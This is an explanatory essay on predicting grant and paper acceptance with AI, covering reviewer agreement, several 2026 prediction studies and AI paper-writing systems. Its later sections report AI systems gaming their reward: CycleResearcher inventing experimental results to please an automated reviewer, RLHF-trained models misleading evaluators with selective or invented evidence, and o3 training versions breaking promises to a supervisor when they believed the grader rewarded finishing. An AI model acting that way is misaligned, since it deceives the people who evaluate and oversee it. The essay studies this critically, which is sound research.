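Some evidence supports the foundation's decision to screen only the bottom of the pool. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application in 81–82% of cases for poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Much of that gap may arise simply because reviewers reject most applications. If two reviewers each picked 20% of applications at random to fund, one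 would match, on average, 80% of the other's rejections but only 20% of the other's approvals.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so some researchers have compared review scores with what the funded projects later produced. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarizes two such analyses of NIH grants. In the first, published in 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined about 130,000 grants. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse typically led to 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer high-impact papers.

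Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the data in 2016 and disagreed about what this means in practice. They found that the scores' predictive power came mostly from the top 2% of applications. Among grants in the top 20%, the scores had an AUC of only 0.54, barely better than guessing. The NIH usually draws its funding line between the top 10% and 20%, so its reviewers seem to predict least well near that line, where their scores matter most.

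Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they can't show what the proposals at the bottom would have achieved, which is what the foundation would most like to know. Citations may also partly reflect a researcher's fame. Reviewers are probably better at spotting a badly designed study than at choosing between two good ones. But they may also give a proposal a low score because an unfamiliar idea didn't convince them, and the text models can't distinguish an unfamiliar idea from a bad design.

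Another option is to train on project results. Sikimić and Radovanović did this for high-energy physics in *Machine learning in scientific grant review* (2022), measuring each project's achievements by its publications. They caution that results also depend on luck and on things absent from the data, such as researchers' motivation. A good vaccine project can fail because of an unforeseeable side effect, and labeling proposals by their results would then mark it as a bad one.

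### Scoring proposals with general language models

General-purpose language models can score proposals without any training on a funder's past decisions. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,267 British proposals in the social sciences, engineering and physical sciences. They gave the models the official criteria but only two sections of each proposal. Because of confidentiality rules, they could use only fairly small models that run offline, so the best systems of 2026 may do better.

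The strongest model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, with its scores averaged over ten attempts. The averaged scores had a correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's scores, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. In 57% to 61% of pairs of proposals, the model would pick the one reviewers preferred.

The low correlations understate the model's performance. If two reviewers correlate at 0.24, even a perfect measure of what they have in common would correlate with either of them at only about 0.49 (the square root of 0.24). By the same reasoning, the model correlates with that common part at about 0.39, compared with 0.49 for a single reviewer.

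The model did much worse against the funding panel. Its scores correlated at 0.14 with those of individual panelists, whose scores correlated at 0.38 with each other. Some of the panelists' agreement comes from having read the same reviews before scoring. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that such models are too weak to replace the panel but might help identify the weakest proposals or stand in for one reviewer. The correlations cover the whole range of proposals, so they don't show how many good proposals would be lost by screening out those the model scored lowest.

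Sandström and Thelwall ran a smaller test on 142 of the Swedish fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma's scores correlated at 0.33 with the experts' when it was given only the title and summary, and at 0.24 when it was given the full text. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses", since a real evaluation should benefit from reading the proposal. They still support the “la Caixa” approach, with people making the final decision.

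These applications come from the same competition in which Wennerås and Wold found bias against women. A model that matched the 1994 scores perfectly would have reproduced that bias, so a higher correlation would not have been entirely an improvement. The models also agreed with each other more (0.34 on average) than with the experts (0.22). They evidently share tendencies that the experts do not, which is another reason for caution in treating agreement between models as confirmation.

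### Past funding decisions as the benchmark

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, built a system of AI agents that review the literature for each proposal, then rank the proposals using more than a thousand pairwise comparisons. In *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, the organization reports that ranking its whole pool took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for its usual first round.

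Stanford Impact Labs tested the system on more than 200 past applications, and it matched the organization's generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that were ultimately funded. Stanford Impact Labs says there is no objective benchmark for the right shortlist, but calls its funding decisions "our best signal for quality decision-making".

That benchmark favors the generalist reviewers, because a proposal normally had to get onto their shortlist to win funding, so matching them is an achievement. But if the AI preferred an excellent proposal that they had dropped, it would be marked wrong. There may also have been leakage if the agents could search the web for literature, since they might have found publications or announcements from projects that had already won grants.

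The organization then ran the AI alongside its 2025–26 round and showed the AI's reports to its decision makers before they settled the shortlist. The reports included points that reviewers had missed. They also influenced some borderline decisions, so the decisions from that round can't serve as an independent test of the AI.

Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, plans a similar test, comparing AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions that were made. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September that CRANE, a cybersecurity network UKRI supports, had already used AI to reject half the proposals in a funding call before anyone read them. After an outcry from academics, CRANE agreed to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’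 to be reassessed* (2026). If CRANE keeps the AI's original decisions and the new reviewers don't see them, the reassessment could show how many good proposals the AI rejected.

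## Predicting which research papers are accepted

CRANE's reassessment will give each proposal a second decision. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice done this deliberately by sending a sample of submitted papers to two independent committees. The results indicate how much a decision depends on the paper, and therefore how well any program that reads only the paper could predict it.

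Machine learning is a convenient field for building such programs because ICLR, another large conference, publishes its rejected submissions with their reviews. Two of the three 2026 studies discussed here use machine-learning papers, and the third covers the social sciences. The studies use different training labels: the conference's decision, the standing of the journal that published the work, and later citations.

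### The NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 both committees judged 166 papers and disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. In 2021 the organizers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23%. As with grant reviewers, most of the agreement was about rejections. Each committee would have rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted. Still, two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would disagree about 38% of them, so the decisions were not purely random.

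Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, used these results to estimate the best accuracy that a predictor could reach. They assumed that each paper has its own chance *p* of acceptance and that each committee's decision is an independent draw. The conference accepted about 26% of papers, so *p* averages 0.26. Two committees disagree about a paper with probability 2p(1 − p), which has to average 0.23. It follows that:

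average of p² = (2 × 0.26 − 0.23) / 2 = 0.145

They then fitted these averages with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If *p* follows this distribution, a predictor given every paper's exact *p* would be right 80.2% of the time on a balanced test set.

Konan and colleagues treat this ceiling as a rough guide. It is very rough, because different distributions of acceptance chances can have the same two averages but different ceilings. For example, the ceiling would be 86% if 47% of papers had a 56% chance of acceptance and the rest had none, but 74% if 12% of papers were certain to be accepted and the rest had a 16% chance.

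The same averages give another basis for comparison, which doesn't depend on the shape. They imply that a second committee accepts 56% of the papers the first accepted and rejects 84% of those it rejected. One committee's decisions would therefore predict the other's with about 70% accuracy on a balanced test set, or slightly less if the true overlap in acceptances is only half.

### PaperScorer

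Konan and colleagues trained their models on 24,888 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2026, half accepted and half rejected, with the final decision as the only label. One version takes the extracted text as input, and another takes screenshots of the pages with the authors' names and the reference list blanked out. They also built a dataset covering several conferences, with 83,656 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers.

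| Predictor | Accuracy on ICLR papers | Accuracy on arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on surface features | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Best general-purpose model tested | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| PaperScorer, text | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| PaperScorer, all pages shrunk into one image | 66.1% | – |
| PaperScorer, full-size page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |

The general-purpose models included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

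PaperScorer predicts ICLR's decisions with 68.3% accuracy, about as well as one NeurIPS committee would predict another's. But it could still be worse than a committee at judging papers, because averaging out noise improves its predictions even if it misses much of what a careful reader would notice.

In a real pool of ICLR submissions, about 31% of which are accepted, PaperScorer is right in 47% of the cases where it predicts acceptance and 82% of those where it predicts rejection. Its overall accuracy is 65.6%, below the 69% that always predicting rejection would achieve. Its predictions are still informative, as with the Strasbourg models.

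The 77.5% result on arXiv papers is harder to trust. arXiv doesn't record rejections, so Konan and colleagues counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings. Some of those papers may never have been submitted to the conference. The model did better on these labels than on ICLR's official decisions, even though wrong labels usually make prediction harder.

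One likely reason is leakage. The accepted papers from arXiv are versions uploaded after review, when the authors may already have made the improvements that reviewers asked for. On papers formatted for AAAI, another conference, accuracy was close to 90%, well above the estimated ceiling. Konan and colleagues checked that accepted and rejected AAAI papers were equally long, but some other difference between the two sets of files may have revealed which papers were accepted.

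The ICLR papers have a milder version of the problem. The researchers used the last version of each paper from before the decision, which can include revisions made in response to reviews. Authors with encouraging reviews have more reason to add experiments, so the revised paper may indicate how favorable its reviews were.

Konan and colleagues guarded against cruder leaks. In one earlier dataset, every accepted paper showed its authors' names, while fewer than 1% of the rejected papers did. The researchers also left out ICLR 2024 because the only public versions of its accepted papers were the final ones, and their page layout revealed that they had been accepted even after the names were masked.

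### Length and appearance

The regression in the table uses only features that a simple program can count, such as the number of words, references to figures and average sentence length. On ICLR papers it beats guessing by 11 points, compared with 18 for PaperScorer. A paper's length was by far the strongest predictor of acceptance, and long sentences counted most against a paper.

Length is only partly a surface feature, because a longer paper may report more experiments, which reviewers have good reason to value. But the same amount of padding would raise the regression's prediction just as much.

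To test how much appearance matters, the researchers shrank all ten pages of a typical paper into a single image. A general vision model could transcribe about 80% of the text from full-size pages but only about 30% from the shrunken ones. PaperScorer, retrained on the shrunken images, lost only 2.2 points and did as well as the version that read the full text. In a separate test with the page order reversed in both training and testing, PaperScorer lost about one point, so it can evidently predict acceptance without following a paper's argument from beginning to end.

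"Paper gestalt" is the idea that a paper's appearance predicts whether it will be accepted. In *Deep Paper Gestalt* (2018), Jia-Bin Huang trained an image classifier on the pages of computer-vision papers and reported that it could reject half of the bad papers while wrongly rejecting only 0.4% of the good ones. But his "bad" papers were workshop papers, which tend to be shorter and have different page headers, so the classifier could recognize them without judging quality. Konan and colleagues removed such cues and found a much weaker effect. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of appearance from that of the text that remains readable, and 30% of a paper could include much of its important content.

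Alessandro Checco and colleagues had reached a similar result with text in *AI-assisted peer review* (2021). They trained a neural network on 3,300 papers from three conferences, using features such as word frequencies, readability and formatting, and found that it could often predict the reviewers' verdict. This may be because presentation sways reviewers, or because careful researchers also write carefully, in which case polish would be a fair though indirect sign of merit.

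Predictions alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Konan and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite sections of 30 borderline papers without changing any results. Some edits raised PaperScorer's estimate, though not enough for a confident prediction of acceptance. So presentation affects the model's estimates, but testing whether it also affects reviewers would require showing them different versions of the same paper.

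### Borderline papers and the 2026 conference

PaperScorer is most accurate on papers that reviewers rated very high or very low. In the middle of the range, it and the general-purpose models do little better than guessing. This is partly because the test groups papers by rating. PaperScorer's score has a correlation of 0.48 with reviewers' ratings, but predicting ratings doesn't help it compare papers with nearly the same rating.

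Decisions about borderline papers are also correlated with the tone of the reviews and with how authors reply to them. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examined 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Among papers with an average rating between 5 and 6, the conference accepted 35.4% when the reviewers' comments were mostly positive in tone and 18.8% when they were mostly negative. Borderline and low-rated papers also did better when authors replied to reviewers quickly and at length. These correlations don't establish causation, and authors with a stronger case may find it easier to reply.

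PaperScorer's confidence indicates which of its predictions to trust. It is at least 70% confident about roughly a third of ICLR papers, and it predicts nearly 80% of those correctly.

The image version's accuracy also depends on recent training data. It scored 62.6% on 2026 papers when its training data stopped at 2025, and 66.5% when the researchers added papers from 2026. The text version barely changed, from 63.5% to 63.7%, so outdated training data can't fully explain the low accuracy on 2026 papers. ICLR cut its discussion period short that year, and reviewers could not raise their scores. The gap between the average ratings of accepted and rejected papers was also the smallest of any year in the data, which probably made decisions harder to predict regardless of the training set.

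Konan and colleagues also gave PaperScorer's predictions to an AI reviewer, Claude Code, with instructions to trust the confident ones strongly. On 500 ICLR papers, Claude Code's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%. But 70% of those papers had been rejected, so always predicting rejection would have been almost as accurate.

The reviewing language model received the predicted verdict before it wrote its review. Its comments on weaknesses then became slightly more like those of human reviewers, as graded by another language model. This could help authors anticipate reviewers' objections. It would be worrying for a conference to use the score this way, because a review written to fit a forecast looks like independent support for it.

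### Predicting a journal's tier

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers of prestige and trained language models to predict which tier an article had appeared in. The "institutional traces" in the title are the record of what a field has published and where.

Gong and colleagues gave the models a short "research pitch" instead of the full article. Each pitch gave the question and the theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The test set in management had 120 pitches, 30 from each of four tiers, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort the pitches into tiers.

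| Who assigned the tier | Accuracy in management |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 general-purpose models | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on journal tiers | 59.2% |

The majority vote covers only the 89 pitches on which the experts did not tie. Each pitch had about three expert ratings, so these were small majorities.

The trained model is clearly better at predicting the tier of the journal that published an article. That tier counts as the right answer even if the idea was brilliant and the article ended up in a minor journal after an unlucky review. An expert who judged the merit of every idea perfectly would be marked wrong in such cases. The model could improve its score by learning which subjects and theories each journal favors, since the management articles came from only 19 journals and it had 4,479 examples to learn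 from. Gong and colleagues call journal tier a proxy and say it does not measure objective merit.

The experts were also at a disadvantage because they had no graded examples to learn from and could not see the methods and results, which editors normally rely on.

Much of the gap may come from where each judge draws the lines between tiers. Six of the 11 general-purpose models never put a pitch in the lowest tier. But GPT-4.1 could rank pitches fairly well even before it was trained on journal tiers. When Gong and colleagues showed it two pitches and asked which came from the higher tier, it was right 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% afterward. The experts also agreed moderately on which pitches were better but hardly at all on the exact tier, so they might have scored much closer to the trained models if they had compared pitches in pairs.

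The trained models may be relying on surface cues. Gong and colleagues argue that they can't be, because untrained models would then have picked up the same cues. But a model may need training to link a cue, such as the theory a pitch uses, to the tier of journal that tends to publish it, and training teaches that link whether or not the cue has anything to do with merit.

The researchers also tested the models on shorter pitches, with much of the framing and detail removed. The accuracy of the trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but that of the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had done slightly better on the full pitches, so its original score didn't show how much it depended on the wording.

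Journal standards change too. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent test set, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. The older training set was about a quarter smaller, which may explain some of the difference. But the model trained on it also placed about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which is consistent with increased competition for those journals.

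### ReviewGuard and later citations

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, wanted to find papers that reviewers undervalue. They started with a small language model and trained it on 16,861 machine-learning papers to write reviews and ratings like those of the human reviewers. They then trained it further on 5,567 accepted papers, this time rewarding it for ratings that matched later citations:

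reward = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − target| + bonus

The target score for a paper is its number of citations divided by five, capped at 10. The model receives a bonus of 4 when it gives a score of at least 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations.

The researchers tested the model on 2,365 papers that were not used in training, all of which a conference had rejected and which later appeared elsewhere. Their main results are rank correlations between the ratings and the citation counts, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

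| Papers tested | Human ratings | Model trained on reviewers | Model also trained on citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 most cited | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| The same, adjusted for field and year | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| All 2,365 | – | – | 0.61 |
| First made public after June 2024 (218 papers) | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Two-thirds of the improvement over human ratings appeared before the model was given any citations. Goldberg and Dawes found that models of human judges often outperform the judges themselves.

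The headline figures come from the 1,000 most-cited papers, which nobody could have identified when the decisions were made. An editor needs to distinguish papers people will cite from papers they will ignore, and this test leaves out most of the ignored ones. On all 2,365 papers, the citation-trained model's correlation drops to 0.61. Rasool and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the citation counts of rarely cited papers. That is plausible, since the difference between one citation and three means little, but an editor would have to judge those papers too.

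Testing only on rejected papers also puts the human ratings at a disadvantage because it narrows their range, as selection did to the Oregon admissions committee's ratings in Dawes's data.

Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. The citation-trained model scored 0.61 on all 2,365 papers but 0.79 on a random fifth of them, although a random sample of that size should score within a few hundredths of the full set. The human correlation of 0.49 is also odd. Human ratings averaged 5.32 for the most-cited tenth of the 1,000 papers and 5.06 for the least-cited tenth, with no steady decline in between, and a correlation of 0.49 would normally require a much steeper fall. If the true human figure is lower, the model's lead is larger than reported, but the discrepancies are a reason to be cautious about all of these figures.

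A simple predictor using only the year and conference scored 0.31 on the same task. Adding the topic, the authors' records and a numerical summary of the title and abstract raised the score to 0.53, slightly above the human ratings. ReviewGuard does clearly better, but it also relies heavily on what a paper is about. It still scored 0.74 when given only the title and abstract. Even the full version reads no more than a paper's opening pages, so it often can't check whether the results support the claims.

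A more practical test was to pick which rejected papers an editor should look at again. Of 91 rejected papers, 20 later had at least 29 citations. ReviewGuard's top nine included three of these 20, and the top nine by human ratings included one. Nine papers chosen at random would include two on average. With so few papers, these differences could easily be luck.

### Whether citations measure merit better

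Citations have a clear advantage as an outcome label because they don't come from the panel whose judgment is in question. They reflect choices by many researchers who had time to use the work. If reviewers share a prejudice against an unfamiliar method that turns out to be useful, citations can reveal the mistake.

Reviewers are poor at predicting citations. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, followed up its papers seven years later and found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among those accepted. They did find a correlation among the rejected papers, and concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

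Konan and colleagues studied 678 papers from ICLR 2025 and found that later citations had a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' ratings and 0.25 with PaperScorer's estimates. If ratings and citations were related only through merit, and both correlated equally with it, each would have a correlation with merit of only about 0.51 (the square root of 0.26). The papers had little time to collect citations, which probably lowers these figures.

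But a low correlation doesn't show which of the two is the worse measure. As with patents, citations depend on how active a field is, and also on what its researchers need. One of ReviewGuard's best-known successes is MMBench, a set of test questions for models that handle images and text. ICLR rejected it with an average reviewer score of 5.25, while ReviewGuard gave it 7.70, and it later received 1,618 citations. Researchers cite a benchmark whenever they use it, so it can get far more citations than an equally good theoretical paper. MMBench may well have deserved acceptance, but its citation count is weak evidence that the reviewers misjudged the version they saw, which the authors may have revised before publishing it elsewhere.

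Gong and colleagues object that citations also depend on the prestige of the journal and the authors' connections. This criticism is fair, though it also applies to journal tiers. Acceptance can bring citations by making a paper more visible, so a model trained on citations may partly learn to predict acceptance.

Highly cited findings can even be less likely to be true. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared studies in psychology, economics and general science that other researchers had tried to replicate. The studies that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that reviewers may apply lower standards when results are more interesting. A model rewarded for predicting citations could likewise learn to favor interesting results.

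Citations are therefore probably a better guide than reviewers' decisions to whether other researchers will find a paper useful, but a worse guide to whether it contains obvious errors. Rasool and colleagues call citations a noisy measure of attention and advise against using ReviewGuard to accept or reject papers. They intend it as an optional second opinion for editors. That use is easier to defend, especially if it only prompts editors to look again at papers that reviewers disliked.

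## Systems that write papers for an automated reviewer

ReviewGuard's score is less reliable when a program writes papers to raise it than when an editor uses it as a second opinion, which leaves the papers unchanged. Longer papers did better at ICLR, for example, so a program rewarded for its papers' predicted chance of acceptance could pad them, much as a patent attorney can change an application's vocabulary without changing the invention.

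### Choosing the best of many drafts

Generating many drafts and keeping the one with the highest score is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a predictor's score is the sum of a paper's merit and its surface features, and the two are independent. Among papers by different authors, the standard deviation is 1 for merit and 0.5 for surface features. Merit then accounts for 80% of the variance in scores, and its correlation with the score is 0.89.

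If a program of average ability writes many drafts of a single paper, the drafts share an idea and an experiment, so their merit varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.25, while their surface features vary as much as before. Merit then accounts for only 20% of the variance in the drafts' scores and, if the distributions are bell-shaped, only 20% of the score gained by selecting among them.

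| Drafts written | Average rise in score from keeping the best | Part due to merit | Part due to surface features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.81 | 0.36 | 1.45 |

Among papers by different authors, those that score 1.40 above average tend to have merit about 1.12 above average. An editor who relied on this pattern would expect the best of the 100 drafts to have four times as much merit as it does. Merit still rises slightly here, but it could fall if something that raises the score, such as an overstated claim, makes the paper worse.

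Training the program on the score goes further than selecting drafts by score because it changes what the program writes. The drafts may become unlike anything the predictor was trained on, and then nobody knows how well the score reflects merit.

### CycleResearcher

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built one language model to write machine-learning papers and another to review them. They trained the reviewer, CycleReviewer, on 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, along with the conference's reviews and scores. For each new paper, CycleReviewer writes several reviews and averages their scores.

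The researchers first trained the writer, CycleResearcher, on 12,696 accepted papers. They then gave it the reference lists of recent papers and had it write three new papers from each list. CycleReviewer, the automated reviewer, scored all three. The researchers then trained the writer to produce papers more like the highest-scoring one and less like the lowest, and repeated the process with the updated writer.

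To save time, the researchers had the writing model make up its experimental results, so CycleReviewer could judge only whether the results looked plausible. It gave the papers an average soundness score of 2.71 out of 4, compared with 2.70 for human-written preprints. The researchers disclose that the results were made up and say they do not advocate using language models to write papers.

CycleReviewer is a good predictor by the usual tests. It matched 74% of ICLR's decisions, compared with 75% for individual reviewers. Its scores were also closer to the average of the other reviewers' scores than a human reviewer's were, with a typical error of 0.92 points compared with 1.16. The paper reports this as a 26.89% reduction, but those two figures give 21%.

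Weng and colleagues also asked three experienced researchers to score some of the generated papers, each of which CycleReviewer had rated the best of 100 drafts. They also scored papers by an earlier system, The AI Scientist, for comparison.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's average score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, before training on rewards | 5.12 | – |
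| CycleResearcher, one draft | 5.36 | – |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 drafts | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |

CycleReviewer scored the best-of-100 papers 1.3 points higher than accepted papers, while humans scored them 1.6 points lower. The human comparison is rough because ICLR's reviewers scored the accepted papers, and they may be more generous than the three experts who scored the best-of-100 papers.

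The AI Scientist's papers give a fairer comparison, since the same experts scored papers from both systems. The experts rated CycleResearcher's papers 1.2 points higher than The AI Scientist's, while CycleReviewer rated them 2.7 points higher. CycleReviewer had already rated CycleResearcher's single drafts about one point higher, so choosing among 100 drafts may have added little that the experts valued. Having the experts score some single drafts too would have tested this directly.

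### The AI Scientist's reviewer

The AI Scientist, developed by the company Sakana AI with several universities, uses existing language models to propose ideas, run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. An automated reviewer scores the finished papers, but the developers did not use those scores to train the models that write the papers.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports a test of the first version of the reviewer, based on GPT-4o, on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022. The reviewer's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 65%. Human reviewers' balanced accuracy in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment was 66%.

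The automated reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, which is slightly lower than a human reviewer's would be. Two human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.14 with each other, but an average contains less noise than a single score, so one reviewer's scores would have a correlation of about 0.21 with the average of three others. The paper compares 0.18 directly with 0.14 and presents the difference as closer agreement than humans reach among themselves.

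The automated reviewer could also miss obvious mistakes. One generated paper reported a "3.3% improvement" when the result had become worse. The reviewer rejected the paper but did not mention the error.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) tested a later version based on OpenAI's o4-mini. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions might have been in the model's training data, and 66% on papers from 2025, whose decisions could not have been. The 66% matches the human figure, but the AI made different kinds of mistakes. It accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected in 2025, compared with 17% for the human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment, but wrongly rejected far fewer papers. A program that aims for this reviewer's approval would therefore have a low standard to meet.

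Other language models can be even more lenient. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine openly available models review full papers. The models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, and their errors were largest, at 4.5 to 6.2 points, on the papers that humans had rated lowest. A reviewer that gave every paper an 8 would produce much the same pattern, so the models seem to have trouble telling papers apart in general, rather than being especially lenient toward bad ones.

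Human reviewers have also judged papers written by The AI Scientist. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes submitting three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 with the organizers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 and would probably have been accepted if the team had not agreed beforehand to withdraw it.

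The team had chosen the three papers from about 40 ideas and several complete drafts of each chosen idea, so one in three is not the system's success rate. The workshop was also fairly easy to get into, accepting 70% of submissions. At that rate, three typical submissions would include at least one accepted paper 97% of the time.

The successful paper reported that a training technique had failed to help. The team examined the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which could make the results unreliable. Neither published review mentions the overlap. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the technique applied to, and a reviewer who recommended acceptance named the wrong part. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

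Lu and colleagues found that the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with newer language models or more computing power. The papers may well have improved, but people outside the team reviewed only three of them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement human reviewers would recognize.

### Rewarding predicted citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the reviewer with a model of how the research community responds to papers. They trained a judge model on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, to choose the more cited paper using only the titles and abstracts. The best version chose correctly for 82.7% of test pairs, counting an answer only if it stayed the same when the papers were swapped.

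They then used a smaller version of the judge to train another model to propose research ideas. For each existing paper, the model suggested several follow-up projects, the judge compared every pair of suggestions, and each suggestion's reward was the share of comparisons it won. By majority vote, three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time.

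When Tong and colleagues used a judge that had never been trained on citation data, the trained model still won 73.0% of the time. No improvement would mean 50%, so nearly three-quarters of the original gain remained with this judge. Much of the gain may reflect what language models in general rate highly.

Nobody carried out the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real impact. The judge was also trained only on finished papers, whose methods presumably worked well enough to write up. An appealing abstract is therefore weaker evidence of future citations when the idea is untested.

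Citations also reflect a field's average taste. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven quantum-algorithm researchers compare pairs of proposals. The researchers sometimes had opposite preferences about the same pair. Rewarding a model for average appeal does little to train it to propose work that only a few researchers would value.

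### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots in a similar way, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a kind of decision predictor.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe what could go wrong if an AI has information that its human judges lack. They imagine a model that predicts what a security camera will show. Someone might steal a diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The model's internal calculations might reflect the theft even though the predicted video looks normal.

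Suppose developers train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond safe?", using cases that people can judge correctly. It could learn to report what its own calculations imply about the diamond, or what a person watching the video would conclude. Both methods give the same answers in training and differ only when the video misleads people. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that even a training set with no mistakes does not favor the first method.

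For a decision predictor, reporting what reviewers would conclude even fits the training labels better, because those include the reviewers' mistakes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more when they were right.

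For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on predicted ratings of such arguments and another on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked programs.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
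| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. They approved 41.0% of that model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterward. Some of the trained models' arguments relied on selective or invented evidence. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators were short of time, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

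A model can become more convincing in this way without having any representation of its evaluators. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for behavior that changes with a model's beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on made-up documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

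| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did whatever it believed the grader rewarded. It had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before seeing any of the documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The trend toward following the grader also appeared, on average, in choices about coding style, though its strength varied between tests. These were intermediate versions, and the results do not show how the released o3 would behave.

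### Where the comparison breaks down

The danger for approval systems depends on how much access applicants have to the predictor. During training, a chatbot can receive a reward for every answer, which changes its later answers, while a grant applicant may submit one proposal a year and never see a score. Applicants also can't change some features that matter, such as the surnames that St George's program penalized. Their situation becomes more like the chatbot's if a funder releases its model, as the “la Caixa” Foundation planned to do.

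Approval is also sometimes the developer's goal. If a user asks a chatbot for a friendlier email, the user's opinion largely determines whether the chatbot succeeded, whereas a regulator's opinion of a drug doesn't determine whether the drug works.

Christiano and colleagues' problem arises only if the AI has knowledge it might fail to report. A text classifier trained on acceptance decisions may contain no information about whether a paper's results are correct, and then no method of questioning could extract it. Such a classifier also has no beliefs about a grader that it could act on, so Højmark and colleagues' result applies more naturally to an AI agent that writes an application than to the model that scores it.

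Writing for a predictor can improve a paper if the easiest way to raise the score is to run a missing experiment or explain the method clearly. CycleResearcher could not improve its papers this way because its results were invented. A reviewer that reran the code would make inventing results much harder, and could also have caught the overlapping data in The AI Scientist's workshop paper.

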